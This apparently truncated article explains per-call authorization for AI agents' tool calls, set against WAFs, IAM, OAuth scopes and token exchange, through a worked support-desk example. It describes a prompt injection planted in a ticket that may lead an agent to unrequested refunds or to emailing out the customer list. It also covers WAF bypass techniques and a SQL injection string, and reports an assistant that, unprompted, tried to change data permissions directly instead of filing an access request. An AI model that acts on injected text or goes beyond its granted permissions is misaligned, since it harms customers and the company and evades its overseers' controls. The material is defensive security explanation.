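# Authorizing AI agents' tool calls alongside web application firewalls, identity and access management, and role-based access control

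## What a tool call is, and what it means to authorize one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which actions to take towards a goal, and in what order. The model only produces text, so the agent acts by calling tools, which are ordinary functions that read records, send messages or move money. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions with given arguments, such as `refund(order, amount)`.

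Organizations that deploy agents often already have three access controls. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests and responses and blocks those that match attack rules. Identity and access management (IAM) systems register identities, verify them at login, and grant or withdraw their access. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, and people or services get those permissions by holding a role. Each of these stops some harmful calls, but a call that nobody asked for can pass all three. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore argues that systems should authorize each action separately instead of granting broad trust at the outset. This is usually called per-call authorization. Before each tool call runs, a component outside the model decides whether it may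 proceed.

### How a request becomes a tool call

Suppose Dana, who works on a company's support desk, types a message asking the desk's web application to summarize today's tickets and refund the duplicate $40 charge on order 1182. The application is the agent's host program. It sends the model Dana's message and a list of available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany the user's text. The tool's code stays with the host. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude receives only the schema and the result the code returns.

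When the model's output calls for a tool, it contains a structured block with the tool's name and the arguments. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all of them created between November 2024 and February 2026. In the message format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that covers calls, the request for Dana's refund would read as follows, minus some bookkeeping fields:

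```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "1182", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

No money has moved when the model produces its call. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host program takes the function's name and arguments from the model's output and runs the function, either directly or by sending a request like this one to a server. It then returns the result to the model in a new message that also contains the conversation so far. The model produces either a final answer or another call, and the host repeats the cycle until the model stops making calls. Dana's request needs at least one round to fetch the tickets before the model can summarize them. The refund may come in the same round or a later one, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that any response may contain several calls.

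The natural time to check a tool call is after the model outputs it and before the function runs. At that point, the call is data with a specific name and arguments, and it has had no effect. With some tools, the application can't check the call at this point. For example, Anthropic runs web search, code execution and some other tools on its own servers, and the application normally receives a record of those calls after they have run.

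A schema provides only a limited check on a tool call. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which the model's arguments reliably fit the schema, so an amount is always a number and the order field is never missing. But a schema cannot express whether this customer is owed this refund. OpenAI also recommends that developers not let the model fill in what the program already knows. If the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should take no order number, and the application's own code should supply it. This prevents the model from naming the wrong order, but it does not help Dana, who typed her order number into a free-text request.

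MCP sets few rules about permission. Its tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but it requires neither. It does require servers to validate all inputs and implement "proper access controls", though whoever builds the server decides which controls are proper.

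### Who is asking, and whether the action is allowed

Much of the vocabulary of access control comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its glossary defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information. In 1975, authorizing meant granting access in advance, such as by adding a name to a list. Surapani and colleagues use the word for the decision on a particular request, which has to take account of policy, delegation and consent. Per-call authorization uses this later sense. Authentication does not settle that decision, because a payments service can verify that a request came from the support agent without establishing whether the agent may make this refund on Dana's behalf.

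A principal is a person, organization, agent or service whose authority a request uses. A credential is what a program presents to prove an identity or a grant of access, such as a token, key or certificate. In a conventional web application the two are easy to match, because a request normally carries the credential of one logged-in user. With an agent, the party that wanted something done, the party that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers: the human user, the organization that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool's endpoint. In Dana's case these are Dana, her employer, the support agent and the payments service, with no sub-agents.

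Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. Systems today often divide the guard's job between two components, an enforcement point and a decision point. The enforcement point intercepts a request. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision to allow or deny the request, which the enforcement point then carries out. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction.

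*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation specification, standardizes the messages between the enforcement point and the decision point. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The decision point answers true or false, and if the answer is false, the request must not go forward. For Dana's refund, the action would be "refund", with the amount of $40 as one of its properties, and the resource would be order 1182. The subject is harder to fill in. It can be a user or a machine, so the designers of the support desk have to decide whether to name Dana or her agent. The specification does not define the policy that determines the decision point's answer.

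### Complete mediation, least privilege and the confused deputy

Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new. Two come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of eight. The first is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and its designers should be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. MCP's guidance for tools that keep state between calls includes a modern example. If one call creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier for it, the server should verify on every later call that the caller has a right to that basket, because knowing the identifier does not establish that right.

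Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The principle is harder to apply to an agent because its job keeps changing. A payroll program has the same job every month, but Dana gives her agent a new one with each request. Her current request requires permission to refund $40 on one order, while everything she might ask for in a year requires roughly all of her role's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings rather than absolute rules, with a violation being a reason to review the design.

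A program can have exactly the permissions its owners intended and still do damage with them. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT in its own directory, SYSX. The engineers had therefore given it a "home files license", which let it write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a license to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

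Every check in this story worked as designed. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had the user's authority while it ran for him and its own authority from the license, but it could not specify which one to use for which file. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it.

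Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could block debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put files there. It could reject the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file, but then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and permit its use. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to pass. Hardy was senior architect of Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system rested on capabilities, so his confidence in the remedy calls for some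 caution. His diagnosis does not depend on that remedy, or on the details of the story, which he called "nearly true", because it follows from the permissions.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document or message, that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker who can write something an agent will later read can try to direct the agent without logging in.

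Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on content from a tool's endpoint with the human user's authority. This closely resembles the Tymshare case, where an outsider also supplied text that a privileged program acted on. But Hardy's user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, and an engineer could in principle have found every place in the compiler's code that wrote to a file. Injected text may change both the function an agent calls and the arguments, and an engineer has no equivalent code to read.

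### Three controls of different kinds

WAFs, IAM and RBAC are different kinds of thing, though comparisons tend to treat them as three products. A WAF is a filter that runs in an identifiable place in a company's systems. IAM is a set of systems and practices that includes directories, login pages and the procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. RBAC is a model for organizing permissions, and IAM systems often use it, so a company does not choose between the two. Per-call authorization can also work with RBAC, since the component that authorizes calls may check roles as well as other facts about each call.

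The common shorthand that assigns the WAF to the network, IAM to humans and RBAC to services is a fair description of typical use but does not define the three. WAFs inspect the content of web requests as well as the addresses they come from, and the Model Context Protocol specification lists them among the intermediaries that may process tool calls on their way to a server. IAM systems hold identities for programs as well as for staff. Roles also suit people well. Saltzer and Schroeder's opening example is an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for his own flights. Both agents are human employees whose permissions follow from their jobs.

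### One request and four possible calls

Dana's role allows her to issue refunds of up to $500 and email customers. The support agent has a service role (a role for a program) with the same two permissions. Dana logs in, and her browser sends her message to the support application, which passes it to the model along with the tool definitions. The model first outputs a call for today's tickets. The application fetches them from the ticket database and returns their text to the model.

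One of the tickets contains planted text. Its sender wrote a passage for the agent to find, with a request for a refund on order 2207 and for a copy of the customer list. After the model has processed the tickets, any of four calls may follow:

1. a refund of $40 on order 1182;
2. a refund of $400 on order 2207;
3. a refund of $90 on order 2207;
4. an email with the customer list to an address outside the company that belongs to no customer.

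Dana asked for the first. Her message does not mention order 2207 or the customer list.

If the call is a refund, the application sends the order number and amount to the payments service, along with the agent's service credential. The payments service moves the money and returns a confirmation. The application passes the confirmation to the model, which writes its summary for Dana. If the call is an email, the application sends it to the mail service instead. Calls 1, 2 and 3 reach the payments service in the same form and with the same credential. They differ in order number and amount, and all three amounts are under $500.

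## Web application firewalls: filtering the content of requests

A WAF sits in front of a web application, so it can block a request before the application acts on it. Vendors began selling dedicated WAFs in the late 1990s, as attacks on web servers became more common. In November 2002, Ivan Ristić released ModSecurity, an open-source WAF that began as a module for the Apache web server. Companies use WAFs largely because their applications have flaws that nobody has found or had time to fix, and a WAF can block attacks on those flaws without changes to the application's code.

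### How a WAF scores a request

A browser's request is an HTTP message with a method such as GET or POST, an address, headers and often a body. The WAF splits the message into these parts, decodes any special characters the browser encoded, and parses the body according to its declared format, such as form data or JSON. It then tests the parts against its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule as a field, an operator, a value and an action. Its example rule blocks any request whose `user_input` parameter contains "DROP TABLE", the database command that deletes a table.

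Many WAFs build on the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of attack rules from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds points to the request's total instead of blocking the request directly. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. After the rules for the headers and the body have run, the WAF denies the request if its total has reached a threshold, which is 5 by default, so one critical match is enough. OWASP CRS (2026) kept these points unchanged in version 4.25, its long-term support release.

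The WAF scores the application's response separately, with a default threshold of 4. By then the application has already handled the request, so the WAF can only withhold the response. This is useful if the response contains stolen records, but it would not reverse a refund the application had already issued.

A separate setting, the paranoia level, determines how many rules run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1, the default, for everyone with a web server, level 2 where real user data is involved, and level 3 for something like online banking. Level 4 detects almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

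SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands where an application expects ordinary data, shows how the scoring works. Suppose Dana's employer has a public page where customers look up an order by number, and the page's code pastes whatever they type into a database query after `WHERE id =`. A visitor types `1 OR 1=1--`. The query now selects every order whose number is 1 or for which 1 equals 1, which is all of them, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the query into a comment. OWASP CRS (2023) ran this string on its public test server at paranoia level 2, and three rules matched:

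| Rule | Paranoia level | What it detects | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 942100 | 1 | SQL injection, using a library called libinjection | 5 |
| 942130 | 2 | SQL injection through a true-or-false condition | 5 |
| 942390 | 2 | SQL injection, by a further pattern | 5 |

The total was 15, three times the default threshold. At level 1, only the first of these rules would run, and its 5 points would still block the request. Google Cloud's *Preconfigured WAF rules overview* lists that rule at the lowest level in version 4.22 as well.

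Commercial products can apply the same rules quite differently. Cloudflare sets its default threshold at 40 and its strictest at 25, so these three matches alone would not block the string. The OWASP CRS project calls such high thresholds an improper implementation. It recommends 5 because some rare attacks match only one rule, whereas more than 50 rules cover SQL injection. Google Cloud tends toward stricter filtering and by default runs all the rules up to level 4.

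### False alarms and evasion

Stricter settings produce more false alarms. netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* warns that a fresh installation at a high paranoia level can raise thousands. Administrators respond by writing exclusions, which switch off a rule entirely or for a particular field or page. Microsoft gives the example of an exclusion for login tokens that its Active Directory service inserts into requests. OWASP CRS estimates that this tuning could take many weeks at paranoia level 4 and warns that a company that neglects it may end up disabling the rule set altogether.

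Some attacks still get through. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a test of ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set at level 1. The researchers ran Burp, a vulnerability scanner, against a practice application called BWAPP. Burp generated 901 SQL injection inputs, and ModSecurity detected 87.9% of them, missing 109. The researchers were comparing ModSecurity with their own detector, which scored 96.9%. Also, most of a scanner's inputs are probes, so a missed input is not necessarily a successful break-in.

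*WAPP* (2026), most of whose authors work at the security company Cyshield, tested version 4.25.0 at level 1 with the recommended threshold of 5. The rules blocked all five textbook attacks but let through five of 11 variants. They blocked all five variants of SQL injection but none of the three variants of cross-site scripting, which plants code to run in another visitor's browser. They also missed two of three variants of path traversal, which tries to access files outside the folder that a site serves. Eleven hand-picked variants cannot establish a general rate, but the results suggest that protection depends heavily on the type of attack.

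Akhavani and colleagues got attacks past WAFs by changing the parts of the request around the attack and leaving the attack intact. A form submission with several parts declares a boundary, a string that marks where each part begins. In one of their examples, the request declares a false boundary in the usual way and splits the real one across two further parameters. The WAF uses the false boundary and finds only harmless text, but the application joins the two pieces, uses the real boundary and parses the attack. The researchers sent 373,670 generated requests through five WAFs to six web frameworks and confirmed 1,207 bypasses. The abstract lists Amazon's WAF among those bypassed, but a table in the paper, dated July 2024, marks it as not bypassed. All the vendors acknowledged the reports. The researchers also built a proxy that strictly enforced the HTTP standards, and it corrected or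 blocked every bypass.

### Allowing only known-good formats

Rules that look for known attacks lag behind new ones. When the research group Team82 published a bypass on December 8, 2022, OWASP CRS began testing it the next day and described a new rule in February 2023. The alternative is an allowlist, which defines what each field may contain and blocks everything else. An order-number field that accepts only digits would reject `1 OR 1=1--` without any rule about SQL.

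*WAPP* provides some evidence of this approach's strengths and weaknesses. It replayed the five successful variants against two fields with narrow formats, a search box for letters, digits and spaces and a page number. The allowlist blocked all ten requests and let through the legitimate entries "apple juice" and "2". In a wider test on two practice applications, it wrongly blocked between 33% and 47% of legitimate entries in free-text fields, but none in the narrow ones. In another test, it rejected the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because commas and exclamation marks had been too rare in the comments it learned from. Learning from live traffic is also risky. On one username field, when 0.5% of the unfiltered training traffic was malicious, the resulting allowlist admitted half of the test attacks on average.

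An allowlist works better for tool calls than for customer comments because a call's arguments already have a schema. The payments service could require a refund to contain an existing order number and an amount between $0 and $500. All three refunds in Dana's example meet that requirement.

### The support desk's four calls

Suppose the company runs a WAF with the default CRS settings in front of its public site and its support application. The WAF blocks the database attack on the order page because the string scores at least 5. The planted ticket comes through the same public site, but it is an ordinary English request for a refund and a copy of the customer list. It contains no SQL, script or file path, so it matches none of the attack rules.

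The $400 refund that the ticket may lead to is well-formed JSON with a plausible amount, so a WAF in front of the payments service would most likely let it through. A rule that blocks refunds above $100 would stop this call, but it would also block every legitimate refund above that amount and let the $90 refund pass. Calls 2 and 3 are wrong because Dana did not ask for them, but the refund request does not record what she wrote, because her message went to the support application in an earlier request.

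In practice, the WAF at the edge of the network would not inspect the refund request, because the support application sends it to the payments service from behind the WAF. Traffic behind a WAF is not necessarily safe. In the 2019 Capital One breach, the attacker got in through a misconfigured WAF.

Some tool calls involve no web request. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists shell commands, delegation to sub-agents, database queries and transfers of funds as examples. When a coding agent runs a command that deletes a folder, the command runs on the developer's own machine, so a WAF receives nothing to inspect.

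### Filtering what leaves the network

A company can also filter its agents' outbound connections. Uchibeke describes NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an agent in a container and restricts it to a list of approved network destinations. If the planted ticket told the agent to upload the customer list to the attacker's server, this kind of filter would block the connection because the server is not an approved destination.

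In call 4, the agent instead emails the customer list to an outside address through the company's own mail service. That service has to be an approved destination for Dana to answer customers, and the outside address appears only in the email. Uchibeke likewise argues that sandboxes in general don't prevent legitimate-looking calls with malicious parameters as long as the calls stay within the permitted scope. He has an interest in the argument because he works for APort Technologies, which develops an authorization system, but the limitation follows from the filter checking only destinations.

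The company could extend the filter to open each email and compare the recipient with its customer records. The filter would then be making an authorization decision, even though it is a network device, because it would be applying a rule about who may receive which data.

### ceLLMate: authorization at the network layer

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to browser agents, which operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. Meng, Feng and colleagues argue that rules about clicks are too brittle to be useful, since the same position on the screen may hold a different button on every page. In their preliminary experiments, an agent that could not open a site directly reached it through a search engine. ceLLMate therefore checks HTTP requests, because any change to the user's data on a website normally requires one, whatever the agent clicks.

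The website's developers write an "agent sitemap" that translates requests into actions. For example, a POST request to the address where Amazon takes orders becomes `PlaceOrder`. The developers or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of at most $50. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it, and the user confirms the selection. The model uses only the user's prompt and the policy descriptions, so text planted on a web page cannot influence its choice. A browser extension then checks every request against the selected policies and, by default, denies requests to unrelated sites. It can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise check out two carts at $49 each.

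Meng and colleagues evaluated policy selection and enforcement separately. On 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, three frontier models selected exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. The models were less reliable at filling in the policies' conditions. On 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Some wrong selections gave the agent more permission than the task required.

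The researchers tested enforcement on the code-hosting site GitLab, using two tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or registering the attacker's access key. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300.

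All 12 scripts attempted actions that the selected policies did not allow, so the result shows that the enforcement works but not how many real attacks it would stop. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate cannot prevent the misuse of a permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue could post a harmful comment. Where the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, users are no better protected than without ceLLMate.

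Uchibeke correctly places ceLLMate at the network layer, but it makes a different kind of decision from a WAF. If Dana's agent used the payments service through a browser, a policy for her request could allow a single refund of up to $40. ceLLMate would then block the $400 and $90 refunds, even though those requests contain no attack pattern. To block a $40 refund on order 2207, the policy would also have to specify the order.

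### Why prompt screening does not decide permission

Products sold as AI firewalls are more like WAFs than like ceLLMate. They pass the text that enters or leaves a model to a classifier, often a second language model, which rates it as hostile or benign. Uchibeke cites Google's agent development kit, which can use a small model, Gemini Flash Lite, as a screening layer. As with the Core Rule Set, the result is an estimate of danger, and someone has to set the threshold for blocking the text.

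Uchibeke objects that such screening is probabilistic and that an attacker may manipulate the screening model too. Meng and colleagues argue that detectors cannot guarantee protection, because attackers adapt to them. Both advocate systems that enforce fixed rules, but they consider the two approaches complementary. Screening could well be useful at the support desk, because a classifier that caught the planted ticket would keep it from the model, which might then never make calls 2, 3 and 4.

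Even a perfect classifier could not determine whether a refund is permitted, because that depends on who is requesting it and what that person is allowed to do, and a rating of the prompt's text establishes neither. Suppose an honest customer complains about order 2207, and the model misreads the complaint and issues a $90 refund. The conversation contains no hostile text, but nobody authorized the refund. Conversely, suppose a customer pastes a phishing email into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine, and the classifier flags the ticket. Dana is still entitled to refund the $40 on order 1182.

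## Identity and access management: who is logged in and what they delegated

Dana's employer uses its IAM systems to record who she is and what she may do. The systems' basic routines come from managing staff.

### What IAM does for a person

When Dana joined the company, the IT department created an account for her in the directory, the central list of people and programs that may use the company's systems. Every morning she logs in through the identity provider, which verifies users for all the company's applications. It might require a password and then a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on her phone or laptop. A successful login starts a session. The support application stores a cookie in her browser, and the browser attaches it to every later request so she does not have to log in again with each click.

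Dana's account also has entitlements, which are the permissions that belong to an identity, such as permission to issue refunds. Employees tend to collect entitlements as they change jobs, so managers periodically review these entitlements and withdraw those that nobody needs. When Dana leaves, the IT department disables her account and ends her sessions.

IAM systems therefore make decisions about Dana at a few points in her employment and each time she logs in. Between logins, applications rely on the session. This is mostly reasonable for a person, since Dana picks each action herself. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don’t care*, an opinion piece promoting a product from the identity company Curity, argues that this is a structural weakness with agents. A login at the start of a task provides little assurance about what an agent is doing at the twelfth step.

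### How OAuth gives a program limited access

OAuth 2.0, a framework from 2012, lets Dana grant a program limited access without sharing her password. If she shared her password instead, the program could do everything she can until she changed it. In OAuth, an authorization server, often part of the identity provider, issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service it calls. OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth, adds an ID token, which gives the program evidence of who logged in.

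Suppose the support application wants to send email for Dana. The usual sequence is as follows:

1. The application sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants, such as `email.send`. A scope is a label in an access token that specifies which kinds of operation it permits.
2. Dana logs in there, reads the list and approves it.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the application with a one-time code.
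4. The application authenticates itself to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The application attaches the token to each request it sends to the mail service, which checks the token before it acts.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this sequence for users who delegate authority to an agent. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Such a token has separate fields for the user and the agent, an expiry time, and an audience, which is the service the token is meant for. The payments service should reject a token whose audience is the mail service, even if the token is genuine and Dana approved it.

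An administrator decides which scopes the application may request, Dana decides whether to approve them, and the authorization server decides whether to issue the token. The mail service then decides whether to allow each request, but its token check only has to establish that the token is genuine, current, meant for this service and wide enough in scope.

Dana's approval may come long before the action, because a refresh token lets the application obtain new access tokens without asking her again. In some companies she may never see an approval page. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connection to a tool server once for the whole organization. Users then inherit access through their groups in the identity provider.

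If the mail service verifies signed tokens on its own, a token keeps working until it expires, even if the IT department has disabled Dana's account. The service can instead check with the authorization server whether each token is still active, or subscribe to notices that a session has ended. Kasselman and colleagues also favour short lifetimes, which reduce the need to revoke tokens individually. None of these measures would prevent the harmful calls at the support desk, because the agent would make them a few minutes after Dana logged in, while her account and all the tokens were valid.

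### What a scope leaves out

The scope `email.send` lets its holder send email through the mail service. It does not restrict the recipient or the content, or record why Dana wanted the email sent. In call 4, the token is genuine, has the right audience and contains `email.send`, so the mail service accepts the email with the customer list just as it would accept a reply to a customer. The example scopes in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), `files:read` and `files:write`, are equally broad because neither identifies a file.

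A company can define narrower scopes, such as `email.send.customers`, which would have the mail service check each recipient against the customer records and block call 4. But the attacker could get around this check by becoming a customer. Developers also usually define scopes before they can know which orders and recipients a task will involve.

MCP lets a server work out the required scope from a request's arguments. The payments service could require `refunds.large` for any refund above $100. If the agent's token lacked that scope, the service would return an error, and the support application could ask Dana to approve a token that includes it. MCP calls this step-up authorization. It would give Dana a chance to stop the $400 refund but not the $90 one.

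The protection may not last. MCP recommends that an application requesting a new scope also request all the scopes it has requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. If Dana approves `refunds.large` for a legitimate $150 refund in the morning, the agent may still have it when it reads the planted ticket in the afternoon. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents the rule as a help for long-running tasks, which would otherwise keep stopping for the same approval. But the rule is in tension with MCP's recommendation of least privilege when an agent's job changes with each message.

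### Four ways for an agent to hold an identity

The payments service can apply rules about Dana or her agent only if it knows which of them is involved. An agent can connect to it in four ways:

| Arrangement | Identity the service receives | Permissions available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows Dana's session | Dana | All of Dana's |
| Several programs share a service account | The shared account | All those that any of the programs needs |
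| The agent has its own registered identity | The support agent | The agent's own |
| The agent acts on Dana's behalf | Dana and the support agent | Those that both have, if the service checks both |

Agents that operate a browser often use a borrowed session, because the browser is already logged in. The service's log then records every action as Dana's, including those she knew nothing about. With a shared account, the log identifies neither Dana nor the agent, and an investigator would have to use other records to work out which program made a refund.

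So far, the support application has used the agent's own service credential. This lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than its staff and shut the agent off without affecting anything else. But the payments service receives the same credential whoever is using the agent, so its log does not identify Dana. The fourth arrangement lets the service record both Dana and the agent.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to. An application can refuse such a change only if it can tell the assistant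 from an administrator. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the change looks legitimate.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents most commonly authenticate with static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts. A static API key is a long-lived string that gives access to whoever holds it. The press release from the Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, says 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. The online survey received 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data.

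In the same survey, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all environments, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure. Strata Identity, which has a commercial interest in this gap in traceability, describes the same 28% in *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor". That is a stronger claim, because a respondent whose logs lead only to a service account could truthfully report tracing actions to a system. The share that can identify a responsible person may therefore be lower than 28%.

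Another survey supports this, though it also had a commercial sponsor. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), commissioned by the identity company Aembit, found that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

### Token exchange: putting Dana and her agent in one token

When Dana logs in, the support application may receive a token whose audience is the application, so the payments service should not accept it. Token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets the application trade that token for one the payments service will accept.

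For the $40 refund, the application sends the authorization server two tokens. Dana's token is the subject token, because it represents the person for whom the agent acts, and the agent's own credential is the actor token. The application also specifies the payments service as the audience and requests the scope `refunds.create`. The authorization server verifies both tokens, applies the company's policy on whether this agent may act for Dana, and returns a new token. Its main contents would be as follows:

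```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "exp": 1791378000
}
```

The `act` field identifies the agent as the party acting for Dana, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the token has no `act` field. The payments service could not tell a request with that token from one that Dana made herself.

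If the support agent handed the refund to a sub-agent, another exchange could add an entry for the sub-agent and nest the support agent's entry inside it. The nested entries would record the chain of delegation, though RFC 8693 allows only the latest actor to count in access decisions. Surapani and colleagues consider a delegation chain well-formed if authority never grows from one step to the next. Token exchange allows requests for a narrower token at each step, but the authorization server's policy must ensure that each token is narrower.

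The exchanged token lets the payments service apply the user's refund limit instead of the agent's. Suppose a trainee with a $50 limit asks the agent, which has a $500 limit, to issue a $90 refund. The payments service can refuse the request if it receives the exchanged token, but would allow it if it received only the agent's service credential. The company also gets a log that identifies both the trainee and the agent.

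Dana's limit is $500, so the token covers calls 1, 2 and 3. The mail service would reject the token in call 4 because it has the wrong audience. But if the application exchanges tokens whenever the model outputs a call, it will also obtain a token for the mail service, and call 4 will go ahead under Dana's identity. Better records would then make the leak easier to investigate but would not prevent it.

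### Rich Authorization Requests: naming the refund

Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let an application describe the access it wants in structured data as well as, or in place of, a scope. The type of request determines which fields are available, so a company can define a type for refunds. For Dana's request, the application might send:

```json
[{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
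  "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
  "identifier": "1182",
  "amount": { "value": "40.00", "currency": "USD" }
}]
```

The authorization server can show Dana a page asking her to approve a $40 refund on order 1182. After she approves it, the server issues a token with the same details, and the payments service compares them with each incoming request. Call 1 matches, but calls 2 and 3 specify order 2207, so the payments service refuses them even though both amounts are within Dana's limit. This arrangement is close to per-call authorization because the authorization server has in effect decided on a single refund.

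Whether the token matches Dana's request depends largely on where the application gets the order and amount. If it copies them from the model's output after the model has read the planted ticket, it may request a token for $90 on order 2207. The authorization server would then issue a valid token for the wrong refund unless Dana noticed the error on the approval page. The application could avoid this by taking both details from Dana's message before the agent reads any tickets. That works here because she typed them, but it would not work if she had asked the agent to find and refund all of today's duplicate charges.

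The payments service also has to enforce the details, which have no effect if it checks only the scope. The details above permit a $40 refund but don't limit the agent to one. If the agent sent the request twice before the token expired, a payments service that didn't check for duplicates could pay out $80.

Biometric Update describes a design that handles repeated requests. Once an employee confirms a request, the system records the agent, the employee's account, the resource and the one permitted action, then accepts one matching submission. If the response gets lost and the same caller tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The payments service could likewise answer a repeated request with the first refund's confirmation.

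An approval has to come from a person. As Biometric Update points out, a confirmation proves nothing if the agent can click the button itself. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. They propose that the authorization server contact the user separately, for example through a phone notification, before issuing the permission. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to agents that need confirmation in the middle of a task. A notification for every $40 refund would also take up much of the time the agent saves Dana.

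Even with Rich Authorization Requests, the company has to decide what Dana may delegate, and somebody has to look at order 1182 to decide whether the customer is owed the money.

Another kind of token, the transaction token, protects the details of a request after the payments service has accepted it. The service may consist of several smaller programs, and an access token that passes between them could end up in a log file, where an attacker might find it and use it for a larger refund. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for only one transaction and fixes its amount. This would stop someone from changing a $40 refund to $400 as the request passes between programs. But if the agent had requested $400 in the first place, the transaction token would fix the amount at $400.

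### What MCP requires and what it leaves to the server

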